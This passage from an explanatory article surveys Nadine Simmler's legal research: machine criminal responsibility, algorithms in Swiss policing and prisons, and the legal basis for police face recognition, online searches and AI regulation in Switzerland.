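Simmler returned to legal doctrine in *Strafrechtliche Verantwortung beim Zusammenwirken von Mensch und Maschine*, presumably the published form of her habilitation thesis. The thesis is about how the law attributes responsibility when people interact with technical systems, especially autonomous ones. The University of St.Gallen places it within the doctrine of attribution, in the general part of criminal law.

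The book's position on the machine's own responsibility is available only second-hand, in a footnote by Spilgies. He lists the book among works that reject independent criminal responsibility for AI, both under existing law and as a reform, and describes this as the prevailing view. He cites pages 296 and 455 but does not give Simmler's reasons. He notes that another author on the list would accept a partial legal status for robots, but he adds no such reservation for Simmler.

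Rejecting machine liability under existing law and advising against introducing it now both follow from what Simmler and Markwalder had already written. They had argued that a robot could one day be guilty, but also that robots were not guilty yet and that parliament could not turn them into persons before the public saw them that way. The survey adds a further reason, because on the functional theory it matters whom people regard as an offender, and very few of the students regarded the machine as one. Simmler would have changed her mind only if she now thought that a robot could not be guilty even in a society that treated it as a person.

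Her publications in between are mixed. In 2020 she and Frischknecht cautioned readers not to infer from words like "autonomy" that technology can meet the philosophical requirements behind them as humans do. Yet in the survey article she thought that the few students who blamed the machine might matter in future, so the idea of an electronic person deserved further thought. She was more open to the idea there than in 2018, when she and Markwalder considered it better suited to civil law.

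## What has she found about algorithms in Swiss policing and criminal justice?

Police officers and prison staff use software to help decide whom to watch, search for or examine more closely, and a mistake can affect someone who has done nothing wrong. Since 2019, Simmler has studied this use of software with Kuno Schedler, a professor of public management at St. Gallen, in a project called "Smart Criminal Justice". They began with an inventory of the software the Swiss authorities had. Later work in the project has mostly been legal research on whether the authorities may use such tools and what rules are needed.

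The project won one of the university's Impact Awards in 2025. It has produced articles in German and English and an open-access book, *Smart Criminal Justice*, which Simmler edited. Her main co-author on the legal questions is Giulia Canova, a doctoral student at the Competence Center who specialises in digital investigations.

They borrowed the word "smart" from research on public administration, where it refers to governments that use algorithms and large amounts of data. But in *The Rise of Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System*, Simmler and Canova added that a use of technology counts as smart only if it also respects principles such as equality and non-discrimination. This makes the term slightly awkward, because applying it means both describing the software and judging how the state uses it.

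### What the authorities used in 2019 and 2020

Each of Switzerland's 26 cantons runs its own police and prisons, so each could have bought its own tools. Between April 2019 and February 2020, the team interviewed 32 people in 14 cantons, 21 from police forces and 11 from the penal system. They also gathered information by e-mail from nearly all the other cantons, and published their detailed results in 2022. The cantonal departments suggested the interviewees, most of whom headed a specialised unit. The interviewees knew the tools well but may have had some reason to present them favourably.

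The University of St.Gallen's *Study on the use of algorithms by the Swiss police* (2020) found that every canton used algorithms, but that most of the tools were not very complex. Three cantons used PRECOBS, a German program that predicts burglaries. It relies on the observation that a burglary often leads to another nearby soon afterwards. The program compares the details of each reported burglary with lists of features that make a repeat more or less likely. For example, a burglar who used a key is less likely to return. The program then marks areas as at risk, and the police decide whether to send patrols there.

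Other tools assessed people. At least five cantons had acquired the Dynamic Risk Analysis System, a web-based questionnaire about the risk of severe violence between partners, though some had since given it up. An officer answers 39 questions, and the program combines the scores using at least 50 interacting rules. Such a program has little technical autonomy on Simmler and Frischknecht's scale, because the same answers always produce the same result. The officers didn't know how it weighted their answers, yet none of the people interviewed about tools of this kind found them hard to understand.

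In the penal system, a program used police files and criminal records to sort convicted offenders into three groups and determine who needed closer examination. The German-speaking cantons had agreed on this scheme in 2018, and the others were developing a similar one. Crime analysts had databases for linking burglaries or online offences, and some police forces searched seized data with IBM's Watson software. This kind of data analysis was the only use of AI the team found. Courts and prosecutors' offices, presumably including the one where Simmler then worked, used no intelligent algorithms.

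The team concluded that automation and technical complexity were low. Everyone they interviewed said that no measure rested on a tool's output alone. This does not fit the sorting of offenders well. Staff decide what happens to the offenders the program selects for examination, but its result may well be final for those it does not select.

### Why they bought the tools, and what they did with them

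Almost all the interviewees traced the purchase of tools to particular crimes that had caused an outcry. Politicians and the media then pressed the police to identify dangerous people earlier. In the penal system, officials also wanted to save effort and treat similar cases alike. Those who had decided against buying a tool mentioned the cost and the lack of evidence that it worked. Many cantons also have too little crime to provide enough data for predictions. Most tools had been evaluated only by their developers, and the team was surprised that none of the interviewees criticised this.

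An officer who wants to withdraw someone's firearms licence needs more than a hunch, and a high score from a risk program helps to justify the decision. But when Simmler and her colleagues asked officers what they would do if the program contradicted their own impression, almost all said they would trust their gut feeling. The researchers call this the "gut-feeling paradox" and wonder whether the tools provide only "pseudo-legitimation".

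If officers behave like this, the software rarely changes a decision and mainly makes it look more objective. The interviews are weak evidence that they do, because the officers were describing an imagined disagreement and may have wanted to stress that they were in charge. The officers also valued the questionnaires for making them consider every relevant point and give reasons, which could improve a decision even if they ignored the score. Comparing decisions made with and without the tools would be a better test.

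Few of the interviewees saw any need for new laws, and most trusted the data protection authorities to prevent abuses. The team was less confident. Every canton kept a database or list of people it regarded as dangerous, and often used algorithmic tools to identify them, but not every canton had an adequate legal basis. Simmler and Canova were concerned that doubts about the legal basis arose only after the authorities had started using the tools. Simple tools can also be harmful, since a checklist can put someone on a police list just as a neural network can.

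### May the police use face recognition?

The inventory is almost seven years old, and the clearest change since then concerns face recognition. At the time of the interviews, the police were considering it but not yet using it. A year later, Simmler and Canova (2021), in *Gesichtserkennungstechnologie* ("Face recognition technology"), described it as spreading despite an insufficient legal basis. By 2023 they wrote that it was becoming an established method of criminal investigation, according to the abstract in the University of St.Gallen's catalogue. *Face Recognition Technology in Swiss Law Enforcement* (2024) reports on a nationwide survey of the police and proposes that "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, should be central to its future use.

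The Swiss constitution protects people's control over information about themselves, and the state needs a legal basis to interfere with it. For a serious interference, that basis must be a law passed by parliament. In 2021 Simmler and Canova examined the cantonal police laws, which govern the prevention of crime, and the federal law of criminal procedure. They found that neither provides a sufficient basis for automated facial recognition. Their 2023 article, *Die Unrechtmässigkeit des Einsatzes automatisierter Gesichtserkennung im Strafverfahren*, reached the same conclusion about criminal procedure.

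Simmler and Canova set out their reasoning most fully in *Facial recognition technology in law enforcement* (2025), which is about EU law and divides the process into collecting, analysing and using data. Suppose investigators have a camera image of a robber and want to compare it with 100,000 photographs in a police database. They first have to obtain the images. The software then finds the face, measures it and turns the measurements into a template, a digital description that it can compare with the templates of the other faces. If two templates are similar enough, the software reports a match. The investigators then use the result, perhaps to question a suspect, and may store it or pass it on.

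Simmler and Canova consider each of these steps a separate intrusion that needs its own legal basis. They consider the analysis especially serious because it turns an ordinary photograph into biometric data. The analysis also affects the 100,000 other people, even if the software finds no match and the police delete the robber's template at once.

Others believe that existing provisions are enough, and the 2023 article examines the ones they have put forward. The Zurich cantonal police seem to agree, since their representative at the 2026 conference on AI regulation insisted that every use of AI analysis had a legal basis. The case for this view is reasonable. Investigators may already seize surveillance video and photograph suspects, and nobody objects if an officer compares the two by eye. One could see the software as making the same comparison faster. France and Germany have provisions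 on automatically comparing images with police databases, and France's highest administrative court has found the use of face recognition in criminal investigations "strictly necessary" and proportionate.

Simmler and Canova reply that permission to collect images doesn't include permission to analyse them biometrically. They also consider general rules on comparing identification data too vague, because people must be able to tell from the law when the authorities may interfere with their rights.

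This answer is clear, but it explains less convincingly what makes face recognition special. Simmler and Canova contrast it with searching a phone or mining data, which do not create biometric data. But fingerprint software also turns an image into a template and compares it with a database, and the police have done this for decades. The more important difference is probably that the police can record faces from a distance, in large numbers and without anyone noticing. They treat this secrecy as an aggravating factor, but it could arguably be more central to their argument.

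They also mention that the most popular systems are about 90% accurate. The figure comes from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. That is a different task from identifying someone, so the figure is little help in estimating how often the police would find the wrong person. But the legal argument doesn't depend on the figure, because even a system that never made a mistake would intrude on the same rights.

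### What a law on face recognition should contain

Simmler and Canova want rules for the whole process rather than a complete ban, beginning with whose images the police may collect, from which sources and for what purpose. For the analysis, a law should specify which databases the police may search and how accurate the software must be. It should also distinguish searching recorded footage after a crime from scanning passers-by live, which they would allow only for particularly serious offences. Other rules should cover who may use a match, how long the authorities may keep it and how the people affected can challenge it.

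In 2023 they used the EU's draft AI Act as a starting point for a Swiss rule. Their later article shows why copying the Act would not be enough. The Act prohibits live face recognition by law enforcement in public places, except to find certain victims and missing persons, avert serious threats or locate suspects in serious crimes. It also prohibits databases built by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet. Searches of recorded material generally require authorisation by a court, or by an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. However, investigators don't need this authorisation when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts linked to the offence. This exception could cover much of what investigators do in practice.

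The Act limits how the police may use the technology but leaves it to national law to give them the power to use it. Even if the Swiss parliament adopted the Act word for word, it would still have to write the provision that Simmler and Canova say is missing.

### When investigators search the open internet

Simmler and Canova made a similar argument in 2024 about information that anyone can find online. Two Swiss authors, Cartner and Schweingruber, thought that investigators could use search engines freely, on roughly the grounds that people who publish something have agreed to let the police read it.

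Simmler and Canova object that investigators often cannot tell who published the information. A photograph of someone at a party may come from a friend who never asked permission. Consent also depends on the context. Someone who writes an "about me" page expects strangers to read it, but has hardly agreed that the police may use a face search engine to gather every picture of their face on the internet. Consent makes the intrusion less serious, but the police still need a legal basis.

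A less obvious problem is that searches also give information to Google, which records what the investigators enter. If officers repeatedly search for a man's name together with a riot, Google learns that they connect the two and may become more likely to suggest the combination to other users. Something similar happens when they type a name into ChatGPT.

Simmler and Canova therefore distinguish between methods. A search engine relies on crawling, in which a program follows links from page to page and builds an index. An officer who enters a name into the search engine uses this existing index. In scraping, a program extracts data from the pages and puts them in a new database, which investigators can search or analyse further, for instance with face recognition. Simmler and Canova conclude that current Swiss law covers only minimally invasive searches and that more intrusive methods need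 an explicit provision.

Simmler and Canova's disagreement with Cartner and Schweingruber makes little practical difference for an ordinary Google search, but it matters once software starts collecting data. The boundary is not always clear, since an officer who copies two hundred profiles by hand ends up with much the same database as a small scraper would produce. Simmler and Canova partly allow for this by also considering the purpose of the search, the kind of data and any technical obstacles investigators must overcome, which is sensible but leaves the police without a simple rule.

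### What Swiss law has done since

Simmler had called for legislation on AI more generally in June 2021. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Artificial intelligence", 2021), Nadja Braun Binder, Thomas Burri, Melinda Lohmann, Florent Thouvenin, Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger and Simmler examined where Swiss lawmakers needed to act. A federal working group had concluded in 2019 that there was essentially no need for new regulation, and the European Commission had just proposed its AI Act.

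The authors disagreed with the working group and identified five problem areas, each with an example:

- transparency, as when a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis
- privacy and state surveillance, illustrated by face recognition
- discrimination, for instance in search results
- manipulation by recommendation algorithms
- liability for self-driving cars

On transparency, they proposed that the explanation should depend on who needs it. A doctor must be able to judge how reliable a diagnosis is, whereas a patient usually needs to know only that AI contributed to it. They criticised the revised Swiss data protection law for not making clear what counts as an adequate explanation of an automated decision. They did not insist that Switzerland follow the EU, and discussed keeping the country largely free of AI regulation to encourage innovation, but they urged parliament to address the question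 soon.

Cities and cantons took up the issue of face recognition before the federal government did. By April 2023 the city parliaments of Zurich, St. Gallen and Lausanne and the cantonal parliament of Basel-Stadt had approved motions on the subject, according to AlgorithmWatch (2023), a group that campaigns for a ban. Its position paper cites a 2021 article on face recognition by Simmler and Canova in the legal magazine *Plädoyer*. Their work is useful to the campaign, although their own proposals would permit some of what it wants to ban.

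In autumn 2024, the Federal Supreme Court struck down several provisions of the Lucerne Police Act in a ruling on automated vehicle searches, data analysis and face recognition. It found that they gave the use of AI too little legal foundation. The judges referred to publications from the project twelve times, according to the University of St.Gallen's *HSG Impact Awards 2025* (2025). These references show that the judges found Simmler's work relevant, though they don't prove that it changed the outcome. The ruling also supports her reply to those who rely on existing provisions, because Lucerne had passed a law and the court still found parts of it inadequate.

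The federal government decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, more than three years after Simmler and her co-authors had asked parliament to act soon, according to Thouvenin's *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz* ("A legal framework for AI in Switzerland"). Switzerland signed the convention that March. It applies primarily to public authorities, and the government wants to make the necessary changes sector by sector where possible, according to the Bern University of Applied Sciences' *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* ("Legal aspects of AI").

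For the police, this approach probably means changes to both federal and cantonal law. The federal parliament would have to authorise face recognition in criminal investigations, while the cantons are responsible for most rules on preventive policing.
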